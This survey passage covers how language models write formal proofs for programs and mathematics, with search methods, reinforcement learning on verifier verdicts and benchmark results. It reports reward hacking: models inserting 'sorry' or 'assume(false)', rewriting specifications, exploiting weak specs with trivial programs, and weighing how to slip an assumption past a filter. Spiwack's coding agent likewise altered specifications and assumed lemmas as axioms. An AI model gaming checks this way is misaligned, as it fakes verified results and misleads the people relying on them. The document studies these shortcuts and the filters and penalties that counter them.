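A model can submit a single tactic to a proof assistant and wait for the result, or write the whole proof first. Bayazıt and colleagues illustrate tactics with the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The tactic `induction n` replaces this goal with two. One is 0 + 0 = 0, which Rocq can prove by computation. The other is (k + 1) + 0 = k + 1, with k + 0 = k as an assumption. Two more tactics simplify this goal and use the assumption to make both sides identical.

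Different tactics lead to different goals, so the possible proofs form a tree. In tactic search, the model proposes several tactics for a goal, the proof assistant runs them, and the search program stores the resulting goals. The program then picks the most promising goal, usually by a score, and can go back to an earlier one if a branch fails. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, works this way and can train its model further on the problem it is trying to solve. In tactic search, the model always receives the exact goal it has to prove, but it has to run again for every step.

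*Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) uses a simpler design. It adapts Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, to write a complete Isabelle proof from the theorem's statement. The system samples up to 64 proofs, and Isabelle checks each one. In a variant with repair, another model receives the statement, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and writes one more proof. In one example, about sums over a set, a proof by induction failed with the message "Unable to figure out induct rule". The attempt had not separated finite sets from infinite ones. Another sample named a rule that covers both cases, and that proof took two lines.

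Baldur proved 47.9% of the theorems in a benchmark of 6,336. An earlier language model with tactic search proved 39.0% and, by First and Ringer's estimate, took about six times as long on the same hardware. Thor, which combines tactic search with Isabelle's automatic prover Sledgehammer, proved 57.0%. Baldur and Thor together proved 65.7%, since each proved many theorems that the other missed. First and Ringer acknowledge that the training data for Minerva, Baldur's underlying model, may have included some of the benchmark's proofs.

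With the smaller of two Minerva models and an equal number of attempts, repair raised the share of proved theorems only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.3%. A repair model without the error message brought no gain with the same amount of computation, so the improvement came from the message rather than from the second try alone.

### Finding an invariant

An invariant usually consists of several clauses joined by "and". If one clause is wrong, the verifier rejects the proof, but the other clauses may still be useful. AutoVerus therefore asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for five versions of the invariants and combines them. In one task, a version lacked the clause `N < 1000`, so Verus could not rule out an overflow. Another did not state an array's length, so Verus could not rule out reading past its end. Merging the two gave a complete proof. Yang and colleagues report that AutoVerus solved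 14 tasks by merging versions that were each incorrect.

AutoVerus also removes bad clauses with an older algorithm called Houdini, which deletes every clause that fails and reruns the verifier until none fails. Suppose a model proposes five clauses for the division loop: x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0, q = 0 and r < y. On the first run, only r < y fails, because it may be false when the loop starts. The clause q = 0 passes because the step condition assumes both r < y and the loop's test r ≥ y, and anything follows from a contradiction. After Houdini deletes r < y, q = 0 fails on the second run because it is false after one pass through the loop. The remaining three clauses are the correct invariant.

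Houdini cannot add a clause, so it cannot supply r ≥ 0 if the model omits it. To fix omissions, AutoVerus sends the program back to the model with four more prompts, each about one common mistake. One is an instruction to copy facts about unchanging inputs from the precondition into every loop, which would restore a missing y > 0.

### Repairing one error at a time

If the proof still fails, AutoVerus works through the error messages. It has a separate prompt for each common type of error, based on advice from Verus experts. It fixes type errors first, since Verus cannot compile the program until they are gone. It then fixes overflows and array accesses that may be out of range, because Verus does not try to prove anything else about an expression with such an error.

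Yang and colleagues follow one task through five rounds. The function returns the first n Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and a precondition guarantees that the nth fits into 32 bits. Verus first reported that an invariant was false before the loop, because it required the list to have length n when the list held only two numbers. The model deleted this invariant. Verus then reported a possible overflow in the addition. To rule this out, the model added a lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. This fixed the loop, but Verus could not prove the lemma. The model added two intermediate assertions, one of which failed. The next attempt made no progress. In the one after that, the model spelled out the definition for the solver and treated the smallest case separately, and Verus accepted the whole program.

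AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 tasks with at most three runs on each, for a total of about $37 in model fees. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues repeatedly asked the same model for proofs for up to ten minutes per task, and it proved 67. This is a fair test of AutoVerus's design, because the baseline's prompt summarised all of AutoVerus's advice and contained the answers to four of the tasks. The separate prompts also seem to matter, since a single general repair prompt solved 17 of the 37 tasks that AutoVerus solved only in its last phase. But that comparison favours AutoVerus, because it leaves out any task that only the general prompt would have solved.

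AxDafny uses newer models and gives them less specific advice. Before each new attempt, the model receives the full previous attempt, Dafny's messages, and a summary of the lessons from all earlier attempts. A model rewrites this summary after every round. Breen and colleagues tested the system on DafnyBench, a set of 782 verified programs from which its creators had removed the invariants and assertions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny restored enough of them to verify 92.7% of the programs. The same model verified 68.5% in a single attempt, and the best earlier system verified 86.2%. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds.

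Breen and colleagues also built a benchmark of 250 competition problems that require the model to write both the program and the proof. AxDafny verified 56.4% of these, including 28% of the hard ones, while a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 verified 11.6%. AxDafny had up to 20 attempts per task, although the DafnyBench results go only up to 15. Because these comparisons are between many attempts and one, and there is no baseline of 20 independent attempts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the error messages and how much from trying again.

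### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A long proof gives a model many chances to go wrong, so some systems for Lean write an outline first. The outline states the intermediate facts and marks each missing proof with Lean's placeholder, `sorry`. If Lean accepts the outline, these facts are enough to prove the theorem, and the system can search for each missing proof separately. Yao names Hilbert, Mechanic and Aristotle as systems that do this. Another system, APOLLO, starts from a complete but faulty proof and uses Lean's error messages to find the blocks that need replacing.

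Lean does not check whether the facts behind the placeholders are true. For the division program, a model might write the lemma that if x = q·y + r, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y). This is true for the integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 5 is 0. With q = 3, y = 5 and r = 2, x is 17 but the right side of the second equation is 20. No search can prove this lemma until the model adds the assumption r ≥ y.

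### Tree search or one long conversation

An agent can also be left to decide for itself when to look up a lemma, when to submit a proof and when to start again. Yao, in a master's thesis at MIT, compared such an agent with two kinds of tree search. The tasks were 423 specifications in Lean, for which the model had to write both the code and the proof. All three systems used GPT-5.4 and had up to 50 model calls per task:

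- The plain agent works in one continuous conversation, in which it searches mathlib and submits proofs until one passes.
- In the search over partial proofs, a parent agent proposes strategies and sends subagents to try them for up to five turns each. It can then choose a partial proof as the starting point for the next subagents.
- In the search over conversations, the parent can continue from any earlier subagent's full conversation, including its lemma searches and error messages.

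| Model calls per task | Plain agent | Search over partial proofs | Search over conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 43.7% | 56.5% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 51.5% | 74.5% |
| 30 | 89.6% | 58.9% | 83.2% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 67.8% | 88.2% |

Yao expected tree search to help because an agent that starts with a poor strategy tends to stick with it. But subagents that received only a partial proof lacked the work that led to it, so they spent most of their turns looking up lemmas again. In the first round, they ran more than 11 searches per submission, about twice the plain agent's rate. Giving them the whole conversation removed much of this waste.

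Tree search had an advantage on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. For much of the run, the search over conversations solved more of them than the plain agent did with the same amount of text. The plain agent overtook it at about 120,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task and finished with 87.1% of the tasks solved, against 72.6% for the search. Yao thinks that changing strategy helps on some tasks, while others need long, uninterrupted work on one approach.

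The plain agent's lead over older methods was much larger than any difference between these designs. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the same tasks in an earlier harness, where it had five attempts, no reasoning before its answer, no lemma search and no conversation that carried over between attempts. Yao changed all these conditions at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes a small project in which he wrote specifications for a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and a free-running coding agent wrote nearly all the code and the proofs in Rocq. The agent would guess an entire proof before running Rocq. The guess was almost always far off, and the agent then changed it bit by bit until Rocq accepted it. Spiwack was most impressed that the agent noticed when a lemma was missing from another file and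 added it there, which older automation does not do.

He found this considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing only the program. He usually used up his weekly allowance of tokens in under two days, and guessed that generating the proofs had taken a hundred times as many tokens as generating the code. The agent also needed supervision. It changed specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct.

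### Changing the program to ease the proof

A system that writes the program as well as the proof can look for a program that is easier to verify. Division, for instance, doesn't need a loop:

```
divide(x, y) =
    if x < y then (0, x)
    else let (q, r) = divide(x − y, y) in (q + 1, r)
```

This recursive version calls itself on a smaller number and needs no invariant. The verifier may assume the postcondition for the inner call, which gives x − y = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y. Adding `y` to both sides gives x = (q + 1)·y + r, which is the postcondition of the outer call. So the specification supplies the fact that the model left out of the loop version. However, the computer has to keep track of every unfinished call, so it may run out of memory when it divides a billion by one.

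*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measures how much such choices matter. For each of 73 programming tasks, OpenAI models wrote four Why3 programs, one for each combination of recursion or loops with arrays or lists. All 292 programs passed their tests. GPT-5.5 then added invariants, lemmas and other annotations, with two rounds of repair. Why3 verified 96 programs at first and 154 after the repairs, including 84 of the 146 recursive programs and 70 of the 146 with loops. Yu and Martins attribute this gap to the specifications, many of which use recursive definitions that a recursive program can follow step by step.

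For 49 tasks, at least one of the four programs passed. The best single type, recursion on arrays, passed for 44. The gain is modest for four times the work, and some of it may be due to chance, since four attempts at the same type of program might also have solved a few more tasks. The 25 tasks for which Why3 verified some versions but not others are better evidence that structure matters.

A program that is easy to verify may run slowly or use too much memory. Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's verified solutions to the easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran them on the original tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The others exceeded the time or memory limits, though none gave a wrong answer. Some of the delay comes from how Dafny compiles to Python. The rest arises because the specifications don't include speed requirements, so a slow program that is easy to prove correct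 counts as a success.

### Where the search breaks down

Long proofs remain harder for language models than short ones. In their two Rocq projects, Bayazıt and colleagues found that models did much better on small proofs, though they occasionally completed proofs of more than 20 tactics. Some failed attempts repeated one tactic over and over. Long proofs are also hard for the people supervising the models. Spiwack's proof file grew to over 7,000 lines, and he did not understand it. When the agent was slow, he could not tell whether it was lost or the proof was badly organised, so he did not know how to help.

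Often a search fails because a single lemma is missing. Of the 138 programs that Yu and Martins could not verify, 62 had only one unproved condition left. One of these programs finds the longest stretch of an array in which the numbers alternately rise and fall. When it extends the current stretch by one number, the proof must show that no stretch ending at the same place is longer. This is true because removing the last number from any such stretch leaves one that the invariant already covers. The model had not written this down and the solvers did not find it. Yu and Martins added it by hand, and the proof succeeded with the code unchanged.

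A time-out gives the model much less information than the message in the division example, which pointed to a specific missing fact. The condition may be false, its proof may need a lemma, or the solver may have needed a few more seconds. Yu and Martins allowed each solver ten seconds per attempt. When that failed, Why3 split the condition into smaller ones and, if necessary, replaced defined terms with their definitions. Of the 154 verified programs, 21 needed this extra processing. Products of unknowns are especially hard for solvers, and Yang and colleagues left out 31 candidate tasks that required reasoning about equations containing them, so AutoVerus's success rate is little evidence of how well it handles such programs.

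Finally, the goal may be false because the code is wrong. Suppose the division loop has the test r > y instead of r ≥ y. Dividing 10 by 5 then stops with quotient 1 and remainder 5, and no invariant can establish r < y at the end. A model that may change only the invariant will keep trying new ones until its budget runs out. Testing the code on these numbers would have revealed the mistake, so it is worth running tests before searching for a proof. An agent with more freedom can look for a counterexample itself. When Spiwack's agent concluded that it could not prove something, it constructed counterexamples to show him what was wrong, and he could ask it questions about them.

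## How models are trained on the checker's verdict

Unlike the search methods described so far, training changes a model's weights, so the model can keep what it learns from one theorem when it starts on the next. Language models learn most skills from examples that people have written, but few people have written program proofs. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub that Verus had verified.

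Proofs are useful for training models because a program can grade them. When a model is trained to write essays, people have to judge them or build a second model that predicts their judgements. Tests can grade ordinary code, but a wrong program may pass them. A verifier is stricter than tests, and it can grade as many attempts as computing time allows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times in a single training run. A model can therefore produce its own training examples, provided someone supplies statements for it to prove.

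### Expert iteration

In expert iteration, a model samples many proofs, the checker picks out the valid ones, and the developers retrain the model on them. The retrained model can usually prove some theorems that the old one could not, so the next round yields new proofs to train on.

To build SAFE, a system that writes Verus proofs, Chen and colleagues started from 45,395 small Rust functions without specifications or proofs, mostly solutions to programming exercises. GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 of them in the part of Rust that Verus supports. GPT-4o and then a smaller model wrote specifications (preconditions and postconditions) for these functions, and 19,017 specifications passed a quality filter.

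For Chen and colleagues, the hardest step was getting the first proofs. They ran GPT-4o non-stop for a month, with a long prompt full of expert advice, and it proved little more than a thousand functions. They then trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion weights, on these proofs and had it attempt the whole collection again. After three rounds they had 9,706 verified functions. They also trained the model to repair wrong proofs by giving it each one with Verus's error message and the proof that eventually worked.

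They tested each round's model on 139 tasks with specifications written by people:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the long prompt | 25.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder before training | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| After round 1 | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| After round 2 | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| After round 3 | 43.2% | 54.0% |

The smaller model outperformed GPT-4o, which had written its first examples. Training on those examples unfiltered would have copied GPT-4o's mistakes too, but Verus had removed them. The third round raised the single-attempt score by less than one point, and Chen and colleagues stopped there.

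*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) ran a similar loop without changing any weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B translated Dafny programs into Verus, and each verified translation joined a pool of examples for later prompts. The pool grew from a handful of examples to 247 programs. With the pool and up to 256 attempts per task, Llama wrote verified code for 27.1% of 85 functions, against 11.8% without the pool. A tree search over repairs raised this to 32.9%. The pool also helped GPT-4o, which had not produced any of the examples, improve from 27.1% to 37.7%.

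### Learning from a reward of one or zero

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights directly to increase a score called the reward. For proofs, the simplest reward is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used Lean's verdict as the reward for a mathematical prover.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the proof y when given the theorem x. The average reward J is then the model's chance of proving x. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the weights so that J rises fastest:

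∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over proofs the model samples, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes the proof y more likely. The factor in front of it sets the size and direction of the change. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on y. It leaves the average unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. With b = 0, rejected proofs contribute nothing, and the formula amounts to expert iteration in very small steps. With b between 0 and 1, the update makes accepted proofs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

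A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the push for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

For groups of eight attempts this gives:

| Accepted | Mean reward | Push for each accepted proof | Push for each rejected proof |
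|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none to push | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none to push |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the theorem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight times in about 92% of groups, since 0.99⁸ is about 0.92. With a 50% chance, fewer than 1% of groups are useless. Some training programs, including Tan's, discard the useless groups and sample others. This saves computing time, but it does not help with a theorem that the model never proves.

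### Easier problems and partial credit

One remedy is to supply problems at every level of difficulty, so that some are always within reach. For example, according to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, AlphaProof's training began with a million problems in ordinary language, which became 80 million formal statements through automatic translation and variation. The developers only needed a large supply of problems stated in Lean, according to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, so the system could practise even on mistranslated problems.

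AlphaProof's prover first trained on Lean's main library. It then trained with the algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for board games. The algorithm searches a tree of moves, which in AlphaProof are tactics, and learns from the outcome. The slides show a reward of −1 for each step, so shorter proofs score higher.

AlphaProof tackles the hardest problems by training on easier ones it generates itself. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the *Nature* article on the system, describes how it creates millions of variants of a single problem, including special cases, generalisations and related lemmas, and trains on them before returning to the original. The model may prove a special case in one attempt out of ten when it has no realistic chance of proving the full theorem, and each success makes the next variant easier to prove. According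 to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. People had translated all six into Lean by hand.

Chen and colleagues also made their problems easier by keeping some incomplete specifications, because complete ones would have been too hard for the model in the early rounds.

The other remedy is partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the fraction of a task's proof obligations that an attempt satisfies. Suppose the only obligations in the division task are the three clauses of its postcondition, x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y. An attempt that proves all but r ≥ 0 scores 2/3, and one that proves a single clause scores 1/3. If these two form a group, GRPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely, although Dafny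 rejected both. A complete proof gets a bonus of 2, so it always scores higher than a partial one. The program fixes the list of obligations before the model starts, because otherwise the model could earn credit for useless invariants that are easy to prove, such as "true".

Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the same model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 35 billion weights. The figures are for DafnyBench programs held out of the training:

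| Training | Proof for given code | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating the benchmark's own proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Each column is based on about 125 programs, and Ma and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint using those same programs, which inflates the scores of all the trained versions. The gap in the first column is two programs, which could be chance. The gap in the second is much too large for that, though it comes from one run of each method. Part of the 93.5% is due to a second model, trained only to write proofs, which tries to complete whatever the first model submits. Without the second model, the figure is 88.7%.

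Under the same conditions, Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% when writing both code and proof, and 95.4% when writing only the proof. The trained Qwen model is close to Opus on the first task but far behind when it has to prove someone else's code correct. This is probably because a model that writes the program can choose one that is easy to prove.

Partial credit still helps only if the model gets something right. Ma and colleagues also used tasks based on real repairs to Python projects, whose specifications had a median length of 117 lines. The 35-billion-weight model went from proving 3.1% of the given programs in these tasks to 68.8%. Models with up to 14 billion weights never passed 3.4%, even when one trained for longer.

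### From mathematics to code

It would help if models trained on mathematics could also verify software, because mathematicians have written far more formal proofs than programmers have. This seems plausible in Lean, where theorems about programs and about prime numbers have the same form and often need the same lemmas. Tan thinks the transfer is harder than this suggests, because a program and its specification have to fit each other and the possible routes to a proof are less structured than in mathematics. In Dafny or Verus, the model must also write invariants for a solver instead of tactics.

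The boldest claim for transfer concerns Axiom, a start-up that builds mathematical provers. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reported in March that Axiom would use the $200M to verify code written by AI. Menlo Ventures, which led the investment, writes that a model trained only on logic, with no code, shows "early but striking signs of transfer learning" to software verification. The investment firm Madrona says Axiom scored 98.93% on a Lean benchmark of software verification, compared with 11–12% for leading alternatives.

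These statements come from investors who want the company to succeed, and the claim about training data is doubtful. A summary by the software company ZenML (2025) describes Axiom's prover as foundation models trained further on Lean. Foundation models are normally trained on a great deal of code before any further training, and Lean is itself a programming language. Perhaps Menlo means that Axiom added no code of its own. *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026), Axiom's post from the same month, covers a different subject, the proof-checking service that the company uses to train its models.

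Comparisons with other systems don't show whether training on mathematical proofs helps a model prove programs correct either. Yao's experiments showed that better tools and more attempts can raise a model's success rate considerably without any new training, so a gap between two provers may have little to do with what they trained on. A proper test would train one model only on mathematical proofs and measure its success on program proofs before and after, with the same tools.

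Ma and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the model trained on Dafny, giving it Rust programs to verify in Verus, which it had not seen in training. Its success at writing code with a proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. Its success at proving given code rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, which could easily be chance. In the tasks that required both code and a proof, 70% of the trained model's turns contained no command that the system could carry out, apparently because the model had trouble with the syntax of Rust and Verus. Some skill therefore carries over between these languages, whose verifiers are similar. How much carries over from pure mathematics has not been measured.

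### Gaming the reward

The reward depends on the checker's verdict, and a model can get a favourable verdict without doing the work. On the division program, it has at least four ways:

| Shortcut | Example | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Lean's `sorry` in place of the proof that r < y | Reject such commands unless the original file had them |
| Added assumption | `assume r ≥ 0` after the loop | The same |
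| Altered theorem | Deleting r < y from the postcondition, or adding the precondition x = 0 | Compare the specification with the original |
| Empty specification | A postcondition that only requires q ≥ 0, so that `q := 0` is enough | Check that the specification rejects wrong answers |

A soundness bug in the checker would be a fifth, and none of these filters would catch it.

Training spreads such shortcuts. Aggarwal and colleagues ran their loop on 100 programs with the filters switched off. At first, one translation contained `assume(false)`, from which Verus can prove anything. That translation passed and joined the pool of examples. The model copied the trick, and soon every translation used it. When the researchers blocked it, the model wrote trivial specifications and found a rarely used command that permits infinite loops.

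Models take these shortcuts even before they are rewarded for it. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, between 10% and 45% of the untrained models' submissions failed an integrity check, mostly because the models rewrote a specification the prompt had told them not to change. Ma and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward and withhold the bonus for an altered specification, and subtract 3 for an added assumption. An agent that submits nothing gets −1.5, so adding an assumption scores worse than giving up. After training, the largest model's integrity failures fell to nearly zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% on the Python tasks that required both code and proof.

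That is good evidence that penalties work against the shortcuts on the list, but weaker evidence that they work against others. Comparing the specification with the known correct one is a reliable check, but the search for forbidden commands catches only those on its list. In one episode, the model recognised that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption, and Dafny accepted the file. After the penalty, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an assumption in different words would get through.

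Weak specifications are harder to deal with, because a model can exploit them while obeying every rule. Tan trained a small Qwen model on programming exercises with Dafny specifications, and its average reward on new exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But Tan found that some of the model's programs exploited weak specifications. The specification of an exercise called "Cowbell Packing" only required a result of at least zero, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. In another exercise, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Neither program would count towards Tan's "hack rate", which is the share of verified programs that change the specification or use a forbidden command. Tan examined only five exercises closely, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from weak specifications.

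Developers can look for weak specifications before training begins. Aggarwal and colleagues asked a model to write trivial programs, such as one that always returns an empty array, and discarded any specification that such a program satisfied. Chen and colleagues tested specifications on correct outputs and on randomly altered ones. For example, dividing 17 by 5 should give quotient 3 and remainder 2, and an altered output might be quotient 4 and remainder 2. The full postcondition rejects this because 4·5 + 2 is 22, but r < y alone accepts it because 2 is less than 5. They kept specifications that accepted at least 80% of the correct outputs and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. These thresholds are too loose for software that people will rely on, but they were enough for training. When Chen and colleagues used unfiltered specifications in the third round, the single-attempt success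 rate was 30.2% instead of 43.2%. The model had reached 42.4% before that round, so training on easy, pointless proofs had made it worse.

Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the specifications of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the exercise and how much of the solution they revealed. Fewer than half, 1,149, passed. On these tasks, where the model had several attempts and saw Dafny's messages between them, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result is not directly comparable to the earlier 0.581, because the tasks were different and the earlier score gave a tenth of a point to every program that compiled but did not verify.

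## What benchmarks of verified code show

The success rates in the previous sections are hard to compare. On DafnyBench, models only added proofs to existing programs, while on Yao's Lean tasks they also wrote the programs. The number of attempts per task also varied, from one to 256.

### Proofs, programs and specifications

In a proof-only task on the division program, the model receives the loop with its precondition and postcondition, and adds the invariant and any lemmas. In a code-and-proof task, it receives only the two conditions, so it may write a recursive program instead of a loop. In an end-to-end task, it receives a sentence such as "divide x by y and return the quotient and the remainder", and has to write the conditions, the program and the proof.

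DafnyBench consists of proof-only tasks. VERINA and CLEVER, two sets of Lean exercises from 2025, cover every step from a description to a proof, though researchers often use only some of the steps. In VeriBench, the model has to turn a Python program into a verified Lean program.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, set several kinds of task on the same 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The programs are in Rust and the proofs in Verus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest of ten models overall, had one attempt at each task:

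| The model receives | The model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.5% |
| Specification | Code | 77.4% |
| Description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.8% |
| Description | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% |

In the first two rows, code counts as correct if it passes the tests. All ten models wrote worse code from a formal specification than from English. One common mistake was to copy Verus's specification-only number types into the executable code.

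Multiplying GPT-5.5's success rates for specification, code and proof gives 7.7%, close to the 6.8% it achieved when it wrote all three. The product is too low for weaker models, giving 2.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which achieved 3.7%, and 0.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, which achieved 1.5%. Successes probably cluster on the same easy problems, and models again benefit from choosing the program they have to prove correct.

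In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) test whether models can write both a specification and a program verified against it, using 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model has to keep using its own specification, even if it is bad. A task counts as solved only if the specification covers every requirement on a fixed list and the verifier accepts the program. They found that the models' own specifications were a major bottleneck, and that more detailed specifications did not necessarily lead to more verified programs, since every extra clause must also be proved.

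### Counting attempts

The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a task, researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 selections, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct attempt. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, while pass@1 is 0.2. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67, but this estimate is too low on average.

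Pass@k reflects what a user would get when the task is to write proofs, because the checker can identify a correct attempt, but not when the task is to write specifications, because no program can determine which of the k specifications matches what the user meant.

Some researchers report a different measure, repair@k, in which the model sees its last failed proof and the error messages before it tries again. Xie and colleagues compared repair with independent attempts on 200 of their problems. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% in one attempt, 20.5% in ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. This is better evidence that the error messages themselves help than the AxDafny experiments, which lacked such a comparison. Further rounds of repair did not help the small GLM-4.7-Flash, which proved 2.5% after one round and still 2.5% after ten.

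A "model union" score counts a task as solved if any of several models solves it. A union of nine models with five attempts each gets 45 attempts, so its score is not comparable to a single model's.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing both code and proof from a formal specification. Its benchmark was far larger than earlier ones, with 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Many come from other benchmarks, and language models translated them between the three languages. Each of nine models had five attempts per task, or ten on arithmetic with very large numbers, and saw the error messages after each failure.

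| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Any of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Exercises from VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Exercises from APPS, a Python benchmark | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| NumPy functions, written as Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |

The last four rows also count a task as solved if any model solved it. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model in Dafny, and GPT-5 was the best in Verus and Lean.

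Dafny comes first in every row. Its whole numbers have no upper limit, so the division program needs no proof that a sum fits into 32 bits. In Verus, the model has to prove this and keep the mathematical numbers in the specification separate from the machine numbers in the program. Verus is also newer, so models have trained on less of it. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals all the time, whereas the models received them only five times per task.

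Lean's average of 26.8% overstates how hard it was for the models. A quarter of the Lean tasks were NumPy functions written in the notation for `mvcgen`, which was then new, and the models solved almost none of them. Without these tasks, the Lean rate would be about 33%. The models did equally well in Lean and Verus on the APPS exercises, and better in Lean on tasks with very large numbers.

The tasks also differ slightly between columns, because the translations sometimes weakened a specification. AlgoVeri is better designed for comparing languages because it has 77 classical algorithms with equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

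Bursuc and colleagues also repeated the proof-only tasks of DafnyBench. The best model had solved 68% of them in June 2024. In the repeat, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%, and the nine models tested solved 96% together. Their summary describes this as progress from 68% to 96%, which compares one model's result with the combined result of nine.

### What agents changed

Yao's experiments, on tasks from three of this benchmark's Lean collections, suggest that the low Lean scores had much to do with the procedure. With the 2025 procedure and no reasoning, GPT-5.4 did hardly better than GPT-5 in the original experiment (24.6% against 22.5%). In May 2026, the plain agent solved 95.0% of the tasks, including 96.3% of the VERINA exercises. It needed its 50 calls especially for the tasks with very large numbers, since after 20 calls it had solved only a third of these. The model also mattered, as GPT-5.4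 mini reached only 57.0% overall with the same tools and 50 calls.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that a system built at Amazon Web Services had resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA. The system runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without further training. An agent can start other agents to try a strategy or prove a lemma, and up to 64 work at once. The agents write only the proofs and cannot change the programs or specifications. A task counts as resolved if an agent proves the theorem or proves that it is false, so 189 is not the number of programs proved correct.

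The best score on VeriContest's proof-only tasks rose from 13.8% to 100% in five months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated an earlier, 1,007-problem edition of the benchmark into 1,325 Lean theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The researchers work at Asymptotic, which builds a Lean-backed Rust verifier. Each agent could submit up to 40 proofs and run Lean without limit between submissions. 71% of the theorems took one submission, and none took more than seven. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

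This comparison involves a newer model, more attempts and a different language. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Tools did little to help a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed all 43 of its attempts on a sample of ten Lean theorems. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting above the lowest.

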